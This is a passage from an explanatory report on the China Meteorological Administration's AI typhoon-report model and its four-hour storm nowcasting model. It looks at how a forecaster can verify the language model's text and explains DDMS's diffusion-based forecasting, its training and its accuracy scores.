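Some of the products may also be much older than the latest image. Han called a typhoon's three-dimensional thermal structure a key factor in its intensity changes, and said the model analyses it using "vast amounts of satellite data". The best measurements of the warm core come from microwave sounders on the low-orbiting FY-3 satellites. The four FY-3 satellites with fixed crossing times pass over a typhoon at roughly 02:00, 05:30, 10:00, 14:00, 17:30 and 22:00 local time. If all four contribute, the longest gap between measurements is four and a half hours,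 during which the model writes 18 reports. Unless the text gives the time of each measurement, a forecaster could mistake an old temperature analysis for a new one.

### What happens between the images and the text

NSMC does not appear to have published a technical paper on the typhoon model. The coverage does not name the language model, explain how it was trained, or specify whether it processes the images directly.

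The kinds of mistakes to expect in the report depend on how the system is designed. In one possible design, separate algorithms find the storm's centre, estimate its wind and measure its rain area, and the language model only puts their results into sentences. Its mistakes would mostly be in wording or copying. In another design, a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, interprets the cloud pattern itself and could describe an eye that isn't there. Xinhua mentions both algorithms and a language model, as well as standardised text, which fits the first design better, but this is only a guess from the wording. 吴 reports that the new 49-member research team will work on multimodal representations of satellite weather data, so the design may change.

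The CMA has been much more open about another language model. On July 17, 2026, it presented Fenghe, a system for public weather services, and started an initiative to share it as open-source software (China Meteorological Administration, *Fenghe goes open-source as Global Initiative kicks off*, 2026). The CMA states in Fenghe's model card, the document that describes a released model, that Fenghe is based on GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The developers trained it further on more than 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of weather-service text and 490,000 examples of instructions with suitable answers. The release includes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so outsiders can test it.

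Fenghe can also call other software, which lets a language model look up the current wind speed when it might otherwise make one up. It would be a natural candidate for writing the typhoon reports, but nobody at the CMA has said that it does.

### Typhoon Surigae

The CMA has named only one example, Typhoon Surigae (舒力基), the 26th typhoon of 2026. According to 高, the model identified the storm automatically and analysed its intensity, wind radius and rainfall. China Daily dates this to September, a month before the release. The CMA has not published any of the reports on Surigae or any figures from them. It is unclear from the Chinese accounts whether the model ran while the storm was active or afterwards on stored data.

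Bulletins from other weather services at least give some idea of what a good report needed to contain. Surigae formed on the night of September 23. At 05:00 the next morning it was about 1,190 km southeast of Naha, the capital of Okinawa, with force 8 winds (about 17 to 21 m/s), according to 东南网's *新台风“舒力基” 生成！路径公布！或将于26日夜间至27日进入福建台风警戒区* (2026). A few hours later the Japan Meteorological Agency put the wind at 20 m/s. It also found the storm very lopsided, with winds of at least 15 m/s reaching 280 km north of the centre but only 110 km south, as ETTV America's *日氣象協會：舒力基將增強為「強颱風」影響時間拉長* (2026) reported.

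On the morning of September 26 the central pressure was 996 hPa and gusts reached 126 km/h, according to Xinhua's *Japan's Okinawa expected to see rough seas, strong winds as another typhoon* (2026). The storm then strengthened quickly, and by the 27th it had a clear eye and a very small circulation. The Taiwanese forecaster Wu Sheng-yu, quoted in 林's *「小鋼炮」舒力基颱風達巔峰！暴風半徑僅百公里 今晚最靠近琉球* (2026), used satellite scans to put the gale radius at only 100 to 120 km.

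Taiwan's Central Weather Administration still classed Surigae as a "moderate" typhoon at 08:00 on September 28, according to 新頭條's *影音/20260928舒力基離臺漸遠 中秋教師節連假天氣穩定維持至0930* (2026). Before noon it was a "strong" typhoon, with a wind of 51 m/s, the threshold for that class. Its gales reached only 120 km from the centre, making it the smallest strong typhoon in the agency's records, according to 張's *史上最迷你強颱！舒力基7級暴風半徑僅120公里 刷新氣象署歷史紀錄* (2026). Zócalo's *El tifón Surigae asciende de categoría mientras se acerca a las islas* (2026), a Mexican newspaper story datelined Tokyo, reported almost the same sustained wind but stronger gusts.

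| September 2026 | Reported by | Sustained wind (m/s) | Gusts (m/s) | Gale radius (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24th, 09:00 | ETTV America | 20 | 30 | 280 north, 110 south |
| 26th, 09:00 | Xinhua | Not given | 35 | Not given |
| 28th, 08:00 | 新頭條 | Not given | Not given | 120 |
| 28th, before noon | 張 | 51 | 63 | 120 |
| 28th | Zócalo | 50 | 70 | Not given |

If the CMA released its reports on Surigae, anyone could compare the storm positions in them with those in these bulletins. Wind speeds would be harder to compare, because the CMA averages wind over two minutes while Japan and Taiwan use ten. A shorter average usually gives a higher maximum, so two agencies can publish different figures without either being wrong. They also define gales slightly differently, with Japan measuring the gale radius from 15 m/s and Taiwan from about 14 m/s.

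The wind radius would be an especially good test because Surigae was so unusual. The network that Ollier and colleagues trained on Atlantic storms estimated the outer limit of gales with a mean error of 48 km. That error may be tolerable for a typhoon whose gales reach 400 km, but it is 40% of Surigae's gale radius.

The Japan Meteorological Agency's best track will be the most complete record for a comparison. The agency's page for an earlier typhoon, *Typhoon 202426 (PABUK)*, lists position, sustained wind, gusts, and the longest and shortest radius of both storm-force and gale-force winds. Pabuk was the last typhoon of 2024, and its record has a correction date of February 27, 2025, so Surigae's may not be final until well into 2027. These records don't include rain, and most of Surigae's rain fell over the sea, where there are no gauges.

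### Can a forecaster verify the conclusions?

Language models sometimes write fluent but false sentences. When China Daily raised this problem, Han replied, "All conclusions are based on satellite observations and can be verified." The typhoon model shows each conclusion next to the data and images behind it, so a forecaster can check the text and analyse the storm further. This is better than text alone, but how much it helps depends on where an error comes from.

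The report can match its evidence and still be wrong if an input product is wrong. If a very small eye blurs in the infrared, as Chanthu's did, an algorithm may estimate, for example, a wind of 40 m/s for a typhoon that really has 50 m/s. The language model then reports 40 m/s, and the image beside the text shows a blurred eye that fits a weaker storm. To notice the error, the forecaster has to doubt the product and check another source, such as a visible-light image, a microwave pass or another agency's estimate.

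Errors can begin when the model locates the storm, and a wrong centre would also spoil its estimates of intensity and wind radius. In *基于风云四号卫星和YOLOv8算法的台风自动识别研究*, 施, 易 and colleagues (2025) trained YOLOv8, a widely used network for locating objects in pictures, to find typhoons in FY-4 infrared images, using best-track records for the correct positions. For severe tropical storms and anything stronger, they report an identification accuracy above 83% and a positioning accuracy above 88%. The CMA's model may use a better method. Forecasters already know where every named typhoon is, so they would probably spot a gross error at once.

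Han's answer works best when the text misstates a correct product. If the product shows gales out to 280 km in the north and 110 km in the south, and the text reverses the figures, a reader can see the mistake by looking at the map next to it. Ordinary software could catch many such errors before a forecaster sees them, by extracting each number from the text and comparing it with the source. It would be safer still for the software to insert the numbers itself and leave only the wording to the language model. The CMA hasn't said whether it does either.

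The model exists because forecasters are short of time, but checking every sentence against its image uses up some of the time the report saves. If, hypothetically, one report in a hundred contained a wrong sentence, a forecaster would get about one faulty report a day for each storm, among 95 good ones. The CMA has not published a real error rate. The images also don't help a forecaster notice omissions, such as when the text fails to mention a second ring of thunderstorms forming around the eyewall, because there is no conclusion to check.

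A rain map shown beside a sentence about rain is evidence for that sentence if the language model received the map as input. If the software simply attaches a rain map to every sentence about rain, readers can still use the map to spot an error, but it doesn't show how the model reached its conclusion.

A prediction such as "The typhoon will probably strengthen tomorrow" may be based on satellite observations, but no observation available today can confirm it. Two forecasts for Surigae could be checked only later. On September 24, 东南网 carried a forecast that the storm would turn north to northeast near the Ryukyu Islands around the 27th, and on the 27th it was moving northeast. On the 26th, the Japanese forecasting company Weathernews expected a "strong" typhoon the next day, which means winds of 33 to 44 m/s on the Japanese scale (ウェザーニュース, *台風26号(スリゲ) 沖縄は強風や高波に注意 来週は速度のブレが大きい*, 2026). Surigae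 did strengthen as forecast, but the 50 m/s reported by the 28th belongs to the next class up.

One success or failure is little evidence of how well a forecasting method works. The CMA would have to save the model's predictions over many storms and compare them with what happened, and with a simple rule such as assuming no change. The predictions must be precise enough to score, such as a 10 m/s rise in wind speed in 24 hours, because a prediction that a storm "may strengthen somewhat" can hardly be wrong.

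So Han is right that a forecaster can trace the model's statements about the present back to satellite data. This is a good safeguard against invented content, but it does not ensure that the data are correct or show how often the predictions come true.

### Other language models for weather

Several Chinese groups have tried to make language models more reliable on typhoons by giving them a fixed body of knowledge to draw on. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Typhoon Disaster Knowledge Service Driven by Large Language Models*, built a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between two items, such as a typhoon and the city it flooded. They used a language model to extract the links from texts about typhoons. The graph has 7,221 items and 5,776 links, according to Meteorological Technology International. When someone asks a question, the system looks up related facts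 and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer or an evacuation plan.

The reported accuracy measures only how well the system extracted facts from the texts, so it doesn't show whether the evacuation plans are good. The graph is also sparse, with each item appearing in only 1.6 links on average, so the language model will have few facts to use on many questions.

A similar project, IntelligenTyphoon, opened for outside testing in September 2025. Its makers include the CMA's Shanghai Typhoon Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and it uses typhoon yearbooks, research reviews and foreign hurricane reports, according to GMT8 Press' *The world's first professional AI intelligent system for typhoons has been launched* (2025). Both systems draw mainly on documents about past storms. The typhoon model's task is harder because it must describe a storm that nobody has written about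 yet.

Researchers have also tested whether multimodal models can read weather maps. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (Azizi, Tam and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these tests. In 2024, Ma and colleagues paired weather charts and radar plots with discussions by American storm forecasters, and found clear limitations in the models they tested. The CLLMate benchmark compared 32 multimodal models on forecasting weather and climate events, with mixed results. AI models have improved so much since then that these scores are a poor guide to what a model from late 2026 can do. The studies do show that such tests are feasible, and the CMA could publish one for typhoon reports.

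Azizi and colleagues also point out the known problem that next-token prediction, the usual way to train a language model, does not directly take into account how far apart two numbers are. If the right answer is 51, training may penalise an answer of 91 no more than one of 52. Researchers have proposed remedies, including training methods that penalise larger errors more. The problem is probably minor if the typhoon model only copies wind speeds from other algorithms, and more serious if its language model estimates them from images.

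### What forecasters' own words add

Azizi and colleagues mainly tested whether text written by human forecasters helps to predict a storm's intensity. For each storm, the US National Hurricane Center regularly publishes a discussion in which a forecaster summarises observations and computer forecasts and explains the official prediction. The team collected discussions for 637 storms in the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific from 2002 to 2023. A language model converted each text into a list of numbers. A second network used these numbers, alone or with 13 standard measurements of the storm and its surroundings, to predict how much the wind would change.

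The networks were trained on storms up to 2019 and tested on 66 storms from 2022 and 2023. Assuming no change over 24 hours gave a mean absolute error of 13.8 kt. Averaging five networks that used only the 13 measurements reduced the error to 9.89 kt, and adding the discussions reduced it by a further 10%, to 8.90 kt. The discussions alone were about as useful as the measurements alone. The networks responded most to words about a storm's strength and how it was changing, such as "intensify", "weaken" and "eyewall".

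The comparison is biased towards the text, as Azizi and colleagues make clear. Nearly all the discussions came out three hours after the time of the measurements, so their writers had seen more of the storm. The average storm in the test changed by 13.8 kt in 24 hours, which at a steady rate is 1.7 kt in three hours. That is more than the 1 kt gain from the text, so the extra three hours could account for much of it. The team removed the table of official forecasts from each discussion, but the remaining prose could still contain predicted wind speeds. They caution against reading the results as a test of real-time forecasting.

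Even if the whole gain were real, text from the typhoon model would not produce the same gain. The American forecasters drew on aircraft reports, computer forecasts and their own experience, and their discussions passed some of this on. The typhoon model's report summarises satellite products that its readers can already open. It can save them time and draw attention to something they would have missed, but it adds no measurement of the storm.

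Azizi and colleagues' system also gave a range for each prediction, meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, but the ranges did so less often during rapid intensification. A typhoon report's statement about tomorrow's winds could be overconfident in the same way, and forecasters would be most likely to encounter this when a storm was about to become much more dangerous.

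## How does the storm model predict the next four hours of cloud?

The storm model has to predict clouds that may not have formed yet. The CMA has explained the model's method in only one sentence, but Dai and colleagues have published the formulas and algorithms for DDMS, a research system. The design of DDMS is easiest to understand as a response to older methods, which work well for the next half hour but poorly by the fourth hour.

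### Moving existing clouds

The simplest way to forecast a cloud image is to measure how the clouds are moving and assume that they carry on. Forecasters call this extrapolation, and researchers often use pySTEPS, a free software library, as the standard example of it. An algorithm compares recent images and finds the shift that best lines up each patch of cloud with its next position, which gives a velocity for every pixel. To fill in a pixel of the future image, the program goes back along the cloud's path and copies the value it finds there:

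T(x, t + Δ) = T(x − vΔ, t)

T is the brightness temperature, x the pixel's position, t the time of the latest image, Δ the lead time and v the velocity, which this simple version treats as constant.

A cloud moving east at 40 km/h travels 10 km in 15 minutes, or two and a half FY-4A pixels, and the forecast will usually be close. In four hours it travels 160 km. A 10-degree error in the estimated direction would then put the forecast cloud about 28 km from the real one, so the forecast position of a small thunderstorm would not overlap its true position at all.

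The formula has no term for growth or decay. Even with a perfect velocity, a young storm with its top at 261 K stays at 261 K in every future image, though the real storm may cool to 210 K within an hour and disappear by the third hour. If the sky is clear everywhere upwind, the program can only forecast clear sky. Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021) write in *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* that the best extrapolation systems in routine use also struggle to capture the birth of new storms.

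pySTEPS can do a little more than copy. It can separate an image into large and small features, let the small ones fade as they become unpredictable, and put random texture in their place. Several runs with different random numbers then give a rough idea of how uncertain the forecast is. But the random texture contains no information about where the air is ready to produce a storm. Since many thunderstorms last only an hour or two, most of those that matter in four hours' time may not be in the latest image at all.

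Numerical weather prediction does calculate growth and decay, but it has the problems with local storms described earlier. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), where Dai is a postdoctoral fellow, says conventional forecasts of small, fast-changing storms are often accurate only 20 minutes to two hours ahead.

### Why neural networks blur

A neural network can learn from past images how clouds tend to grow and dissipate. ConvLSTM, which researchers in Hong Kong introduced in 2015 for radar images, combines two older types of network, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the convolutional network, which D-PRINT uses on typhoon images. An LSTM updates a running memory with each new input, and learned controls set how much of the old memory it erases. In ConvLSTM, the memory is laid out like a map, so the network can keep a record that a cloud in a certain place has been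 cooling.

PredRNN, a later design, stacks several such layers and adds a second memory that passes up through them and then on to the next time step. This lets fine detail from the lower layers and broad patterns from the upper ones influence each other. Such networks are called recurrent because they repeat the same calculation. They usually predict one image, feed it back in as if it were an observation, and predict the next. At 15-minute intervals, a four-hour forecast takes 16 rounds, and an error in an early image affects all the later ones.

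The blur comes mainly from how researchers train these networks. The training software compares each predicted image with the real one, squares the error at every pixel, and adjusts the network to reduce the average. This favours in-between values when the storm's position is uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a storm top at 210 K is equally likely to appear over either of two neighbouring pixels, and the other pixel will show bare ground at 290 K. A network that places the storm at one pixel is exactly right half the time and 80 K off at both pixels the other half, so its average squared error is 3,200. A network that predicts 250 K for both pixels is always 40 K off, so its average squared error is 1,600.

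So the training favours a forecast of 250 K, although neither pixel will have that temperature. The forecast also contains no cloud top near 210 K, so a forecaster looking for dangerous storms would find none. At longer lead times the storm could be in more places, which makes the average even flatter. Averaging blurs large cloud sheets much less than small storms. Ravuri and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier neural networks for rainfall, which predict light rain accurately but produce blurry forecasts at longer lead times.

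### Learned growth and decay in NowcastNet

NowcastNet, which researchers from Tsinghua University and the CMA published in 2023, combines extrapolation with learning. Its first stage moves the rain on a radar map and then changes its intensity:

xₙ₊₁ = A(xₙ, vₙ) + sₙ

Here xₙ is the rain map at step n, vₙ is a map of velocities, A is the operation that moves the rain along them, and sₙ is a map of how much the rain strengthens or weakens. A neural network estimates vₙ and sₙ from past radar maps. Unlike pySTEPS, the system can therefore predict that a shower will grow, or that one will start where it was dry. A second network adds the fine detail that the first stage tends to lose.

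NowcastNet was designed for radar and for forecasts up to three hours ahead. Adapting it to satellite images requires more than changing the input. In an infrared image, high ice cloud may drift east while lower clouds beside it move north, and one velocity per pixel cannot describe both where they cross. A rain map is also zero over most of its area, while every pixel of an infrared image has a brightness temperature. Even under clear skies, that temperature changes through the day as the ground warms and cools.

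### The parts of DDMS

DDMS takes in eight images of the 10.8-micrometre channel, 15 minutes apart, and produces the next 16 at the same interval. At 4 km per pixel, its forecast area of 20 million square kilometres comes to about 1.25 million pixels per image, or some 20 million temperatures per forecast. It works in five steps:

1. A recurrent predictor turns the eight past images into a smooth first forecast of all 16 future ones.
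2. A motion encoder, another neural network, condenses the movement in this forecast into a set of numbers.
3. A diffusion model uses these numbers to generate an estimate of the difference between the smooth forecast and the real future images.
4. The program adds the estimated difference, multiplied by a weight, to the smooth forecast.
5. A separate network marks the convective cloud in the finished images.

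The Standard's *HKUST develops AI model to warn of severe weather* describes the same split, with one branch for "deterministic forecasts" and another for "stochastic components". A stochastic branch's output depends partly on random numbers, so unlike a deterministic branch, it can give different outputs for the same input.

The diffusion model only has to supply what the smooth forecast is missing. Where that forecast is already good, the difference the model has to add is close to zero. A diffusion model could in principle generate the whole cloud image from noise, but it would then also have to place every large cloud system correctly.

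Yu, Li, Ye and Dai of the DDMS team had used this approach before, in *DiffCast*. *DiffCast* combined a deterministic predictor with a diffusion model for radar images of rain. It treats the weather as a broad, predictable movement plus local variations that are partly random. Developers can replace the deterministic predictor and keep the rest of the design.

### Adding noise and removing it

The diffusion model learns by restoring data that the training software has deliberately spoiled. HKUST summarises the method as adding noise to satellite data and learning the reverse process. In DDMS, the data in question are the differences between the real images and the smooth forecast:

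r₀ = X − μ

X stands for the real future images and μ for the recurrent predictor's version of them. Both are available in training, because the training sequences come from the past. The software then mixes the difference with noise:

rₖ = √ᾱₖ · r₀ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε

The symbol ε is random noise, drawn separately for each pixel from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number k is the noise step, and rₖ is the noisy difference at that step. The developers fix ᾱₖ (read "alpha-bar k") in advance for every step. As k increases, ᾱₖ falls from near 1, where almost all of the original difference remains, towards 0, where almost only noise is left.

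The network receives the noisy difference and has to estimate the noise in it. Training reduces this loss, the number that measures how badly the network is doing:

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(rₖ, k, m)‖² ]

ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise, and θ stands for all its adjustable parameters. Its inputs are the noisy difference rₖ, the step number k and the motion encoder's output m. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared errors over all pixels, and E means the average over many training examples, noise steps and random draws.

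To make a forecast, the program runs the process backwards. It starts with pure noise in place of the difference, has the network estimate the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats this at the next lower step. After the last step it has an estimated difference, r̂. Each step requires another run of a large network, so diffusion models are slower than a network that gives its answer in one pass. According to Meteorological Technology International, the DDMS team wants to make the model more efficient.

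This loss is also an average squared error, but the result is not blurry because the program works in small steps from random noise. At the start of a forecast, when the input is nearly all noise, the network's best estimate of the difference is a blurry average of everything that could happen. The program moves only a small way towards that estimate, and the random starting values make some possibilities slightly more likely than others. In the example with two pixels, the noise might happen to be a little lower at the left one. The network's next estimate then gives more weight to a storm on the left, and by the last step the storm is clearly on one side.

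With different random numbers, the model could put the same storm on the right. A sharp image therefore shows only one plausible future, and it can show the storm in the wrong place. In the two-pixel example, the sharp forecast has, on average, twice the squared error of the blurred one. Forecasters can still prefer the sharp forecast because it shows how cold the storm will be, and running the model several times would show where else the storm might form.

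Meteorological Technology International's summary of the CMA's account says the model simulates the random movements of convective clouds "as a physical diffusion process". The idea behind diffusion models comes from physics, where particles of ink spread through water until no pattern is left. But the phrase is easy to misread, because the noise steps in DDMS are stages of a calculation and do not correspond to minutes of weather. The diffusion model does not calculate air pressure, moisture or the heat released by condensation. The same article reports that the team plans to explore integrating meteorological laws more deeply into the model.

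### One pixel in numbers

Suppose the smooth forecast for one pixel, four hours ahead, is 250 K, but the satellite later measures 210 K because a thunderstorm has developed. All the numbers in this example are invented. The true difference is −40 K. Networks work best with small numbers, so the software divides this by, say, 50 K, which gives r₀ = −0.8.

In training, the software picks a noise step at which ᾱₖ is 0.64. The square root of 0.64 is 0.8, and the square root of the remaining 0.36 is 0.6. If the random draw for this pixel is 0.5, the noisy difference is

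rₖ = 0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.34

The network receives −0.34, together with the noisy values of the other pixels, the step number and the motion data. Suppose it estimates this pixel's noise as 0.4, when the true value is 0.5. The squared error is (0.5 − 0.4)², or 0.01, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce this error. Removing the estimated noise gives (−0.34 − 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.8 = −0.725, or about −36 K, which is close to the true −40 K.

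In a real forecast, the true difference is unknown, so the program starts by filling the pixel with a random number, perhaps 1.3, and reduces the noise step by step. If the result is −0.72, the estimated difference is −36 K, and simply adding it to the smooth forecast would give 214 K. That is cold enough for a storm top and 4 K from the correct temperature.

### A correction that shrinks with time

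DDMS does not always add the whole difference. The final formula is

X̂ⱼ = μⱼ + w(u) · r̂ⱼ, with w(u) = ½(1 − u) + 1 / (1 + e²ᵘ)

X̂ⱼ is the jth finished forecast image, with j running from 1 to 16. μⱼ is the smooth forecast for that image, and r̂ⱼ is the difference that the diffusion model has generated. The weight w depends on u, which rises from 0 for the first image to 15/32 for the last. The constant e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Over this range of u, w(u) stays within 0.02 of 1 − u, so the weight falls in nearly a straight line.

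The table shows what happens to the invented pixel if the smooth forecast is 250 K and the generated difference is −36 K at every lead time.

| Lead time | u | Weight | Correction (K) | Final forecast (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0 | 1.00 | −36 | 214 |
| 1 hour | 3/32 | 0.91 | −33 | 217 |
| 2 hours | 7/32 | 0.78 | −28 | 222 |
| 3 hours | 11/32 | 0.66 | −24 | 226 |
| 4 hours | 15/32 | 0.55 | −20 | 230 |

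In the last image, the diffusion model's estimate is nearly right, but the finished forecast is 20 K too warm. For the forecast to reach 210 K, the diffusion model would have to generate a difference of −73 K. The last hour of a DDMS forecast therefore depends more on the smooth predictor than the first hour does, and averaging blurs that last hour the most.

There is a good reason to accept this. At four hours, the diffusion model can easily put a storm in the wrong place, and a smaller correction does less harm if it is wrong. Suppose that the true and generated differences both average zero, have the same variance σ², and have a correlation of ρ. With a weight of w, the average squared error is

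σ²(1 − 2ρw + w²)

The error is smallest when the weight w equals the correlation ρ. If the correlation at four hours were 0.55, a weight of 0.55 would leave an error of 0.70σ², compared with 0.90σ² for the full correction. If the correlation were below 0.5, adding the full correction would be worse than adding nothing. This is only a simplified model of why a falling weight can help, and the real correlations may be quite different.

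The weight also depends only on the lead time, so a slow-moving line of storms that the diffusion model predicts well gets the same reduction as scattered summer thunderstorms that it can hardly predict. When a storm weakens towards the end of a DDMS sequence, the formula may have caused some of the weakening.

### Marking the dangerous clouds

The 16 finished images contain only temperatures, so DDMS needs another step to identify convective cloud. Instead of NSMC's 210 K rule, it uses a segmentation network to classify each pixel as convective or not.

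According to Dai and colleagues, the experts who marked the training data for this network followed 12 rules. Because they also consulted visible light and radar, DDMS indirectly uses information that its single infrared channel doesn't contain. A patch of cloud at 225 K with the shape and surroundings of a growing storm can count as convective, while a colder sheet of old ice cloud can be left out.

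In a forecast, the network has less information than the experts had, because there are no visible or radar images of the next four hours. It has to identify storms from predicted infrared images alone. These differ from real images, especially in the last hour, when the smaller correction leaves storm tops too warm. A network trained on real images with sharp, cold tops may miss storms that appear only faintly in the forecast. But it doesn't need a pixel to reach 210 K, so it can still mark the invented storm at 230 K if the surrounding pattern resembles a storm's.

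Because the system predicts cloud and marks storms in separate steps, developers can check whether a false alarm came from a wrong cloud prediction or from the segmentation network mislabelling a correct one. They can also retrain one part without the other. A system that went straight from past images to a warning map would be harder to check.

The marks are still human judgements about cloud and do not record whether hail fell or a river flooded. The network therefore learns to find clouds that experts consider convective, which is a little different from finding clouds that do damage. Experts may also disagree about where a storm ends and its harmless ice cloud begins. The 12 rules should reduce these disagreements, though some will remain.

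### Four years of images

Dai and colleagues trained the model on 441,895 sequences of FY-4A images from 2018 to 2021. Each sequence covers six hours, with eight past and 16 future images. Four years have only about 140,000 starting times at 15-minute intervals, so many sequences must share a starting time, presumably because they show different parts of the same large image. Others will overlap in time. The training data therefore contains far fewer separate storms than the number of sequences suggests.

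The same four summers also supply all the examples of rare events. If a certain kind of storm occurred on only five days, it may appear in hundreds of overlapping training sequences, but they all come from those five days. The team tested the model on images from May to August of 2022 and 2023, according to HKUST. Using later years prevents the same storm from appearing in both training and testing.

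Training took about 30 days on eight GPUs, or about 5,760 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the computing would cost less than $12,000, so its price is unlikely to stop the CMA from retraining the model if it changes to another satellite. Collecting the satellite images and paying experts to mark clouds probably costs more. Su Hui, an HKUST professor who co-authored the study, says the algorithm can work with data from different satellites.

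Using only one channel limits what DDMS can predict, however much it is trained. Before a storm forms, moisture may build up near the ground or winds may converge along a line, and neither shows clearly at 10.8 micrometres. The recurrent predictor can learn that storms often appear over certain mountains on hot afternoons, and it can recognise small clouds that have started to cool. If the sky is still clear in all eight input images, they provide little information about where a storm will form. DDMS should therefore be better at predicting how young storms will grow than exactly where the first cloud will appear.

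### Does the released model work the same way?

According to 高 and 吴, the storm model's core innovation is to split changes in cloud images into "the overall movement of large systems" and "the local growth and decay of small systems". Several Chinese reports carry this CMA explanation in almost the same words.

That fits DDMS fairly well. The smooth first forecast keeps large systems because averaging hardly affects them. A cloud sheet 1,000 km wide still overlaps 97% of its original width if it shifts 30 km east or west, so the average of its possible positions still looks like a cloud sheet. A storm 10 km wide shifted by the same distance would not overlap at all, so it nearly disappears from the average. The diffusion model then has to restore it, along with any growth or decay the smooth forecast missed.

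The two parts' roles overlap in the actual calculation. The recurrent predictor can also learn to make clouds grow and die. If it places the edge of a large system too far east, the difference between forecast and reality includes a cold strip on the western side and a warm one on the eastern side. The diffusion model must then correct the large system's movement, a task the CMA's description assigns to the recurrent predictor. The CMA's sentence is a reasonable simplification of DDMS, though it may not refer to DDMS.

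The CMA's wording alone is weak evidence that it does. NowcastNet also separates movement from growth and decay, but it doesn't use a diffusion model. DiffCast, which combines broad movement with local variation, matches the CMA's phrase at least as closely as DDMS does. The reports by 高 and 吴 mention only "AI technology" and don't give the number of images or the infrared channels that the released model uses.

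Stronger evidence links the storm model to DDMS. China Daily calls the published DDMS paper a study "on the model". Both DDMS and the storm model use two hours of FY-4 images to predict the next four hours of cloud, then identify convective areas. Three of the study's co-authors, Wang Jingsong, Xian Di and Qin Danyu, work at NSMC, which hosted the release. The China Meteorological Administration's *Satellite Data powers new breakthroughs in weather forecasting research* earlier described DDMS as Wang's work with outside researchers and credited it with extending the lead time for severe convection to four hours. The CMA now credits the storm model with the same extension.

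The released model is therefore probably DDMS or a descendant of it, with a deterministic forecast and a generated correction. It is unlikely to be an exact copy, because FY-4A is no longer in its main role and the CMA has probably retrained or adjusted the model for a newer satellite. The CMA could also have added channels, replaced the recurrent predictor, or changed the weight that shrinks the correction. Any of these changes could make the forecasts better or worse than the published system's.

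## How accurate is the four-hour forecast?

In the best month of its published test, DDMS correctly forecast about half of the convective cloud that appeared, and about 40% of the convective cloud it forecast did not appear. Coverage of the October release includes no comparable scores for the storm model, so the results from DDMS, the research system, are the best available guide to its accuracy.

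Dai and colleagues tested DDMS on FY-4A images from May to August in 2022 and 2023. They compared it with pySTEPS, which carries existing clouds forward, and NowcastNet, which also learns how storms grow and weaken. The detailed scores come from a February 2025 revision of their preprint, so the final scores in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) may differ. Because the images cover only May to August, the test cannot show how DDMS handles early-spring hailstorms or October thunderstorms, although HKUST describes it as stable "throughout different seasons".

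### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each pixel in a forecast image has one of four outcomes. If DDMS marks convective cloud and the later satellite image has it too, the pixel is a hit. Convective cloud that DDMS failed to mark is a miss, and a mark with no convective cloud is a false alarm. The fourth outcome, no mark and no storm, is by far the most common. Three standard scores leave it out:

POD = hits / (hits + misses)

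FAR = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The probability of detection (POD) is the share of observed events that the system predicted, and the false alarm ratio (FAR) is the share of predicted events that did not occur. The critical success index (CSI) combines misses and false alarms in one number.

Counting correctly forecast storm-free pixels would make almost any forecast look good. If convective cloud covers 3% of the map, a program that never forecasts a storm is right for 97% of pixels, but its POD and CSI are both zero. A program that marks every pixel as a storm has a perfect POD of 1, but its FAR is 0.97 and its CSI is only 0.03. Marking 3% of the pixels at random gives a CSI of about 0.015.

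These are the monthly scores for DDMS with the correction that shrinks with lead time:

| Score | Perfect value | Worst month | Best month |
|---|---|---|---|
| POD | 1 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| FAR | 0 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| CSI | 1 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

DDMS is far better than chance, but it still makes many errors in a good month. Even averaged over a month, 40 to 51% of the pixels it marked were false alarms. Meteorological Technology International reported that the model maintains "high reliability" at two to four hours, but that can only be true in comparison with other methods.

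### June 2022 in numbers

The June 2022 scores were at the good end of all three ranges, with a FAR of 0.399, a CSI of 0.403 and a POD of 0.512. A POD of 0.512 means that DDMS correctly forecast about 51% of the 4 km pixels where convective cloud appeared.

The FAR then gives the number of false alarms. If 39.9% of the marked pixels were wrong, the 512 hits were the other 60.1%, so DDMS marked about 852 pixels in total and 340 of these were false alarms. The CSI should therefore be

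512 / (512 + 488 + 340) = 0.38

which is a little lower than the reported 0.403. Averaging may explain the gap. If the team calculated the three scores separately for many images and then averaged each one, the averages no longer have to fit together. Suppose half the images were easy to forecast and half were hard, with these invented scores:

| Images | POD | FAR | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.57 |
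| Harder half | 0.324 | 0.548 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.512 | 0.399 | 0.40 |

The average POD and FAR equal the June 2022 values, and the average CSI is 0.40, close to the reported value. Real forecasts vary this way from day to day and from the first hour to the fourth.

By the same arithmetic, DDMS marked too little cloud that month, 852 pixels for every 1,000 observed. One possible cause is the shrinking correction, which can leave storm tops too warm late in the sequence. A forecaster who knew about this tendency could take faint storms at that stage more seriously.

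### The score at hour four

Dai and colleagues do not state which lead times the monthly scores cover. If they averaged over all 16 images, the mean lead time is 127.5 minutes, so the scores roughly describe a two-hour forecast. Dai and colleagues plot the score against lead time but do not give a number for the fourth hour.

The four-hour score is almost certainly below the average, because errors in position and growth accumulate. In the invented example above, the CSI could be 0.40 for the month but only 0.23 for the harder half of the images. If that half were the last two hours, the score at hour four would be below 0.23.

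HKUST says DDMS has "particularly strong accuracy" between two and four hours, where conventional models fail most. This probably refers to its advantage over those models, and that advantage can grow in percentage terms even as DDMS's own forecasts get worse. Suppose DDMS scores 0.60 after half an hour and its nearest competitor scores 0.57, putting DDMS 5% ahead. If the scores fall to 0.22 and 0.19 by the fourth hour, DDMS is 16% ahead, even though its own score has fallen by nearly two-thirds.

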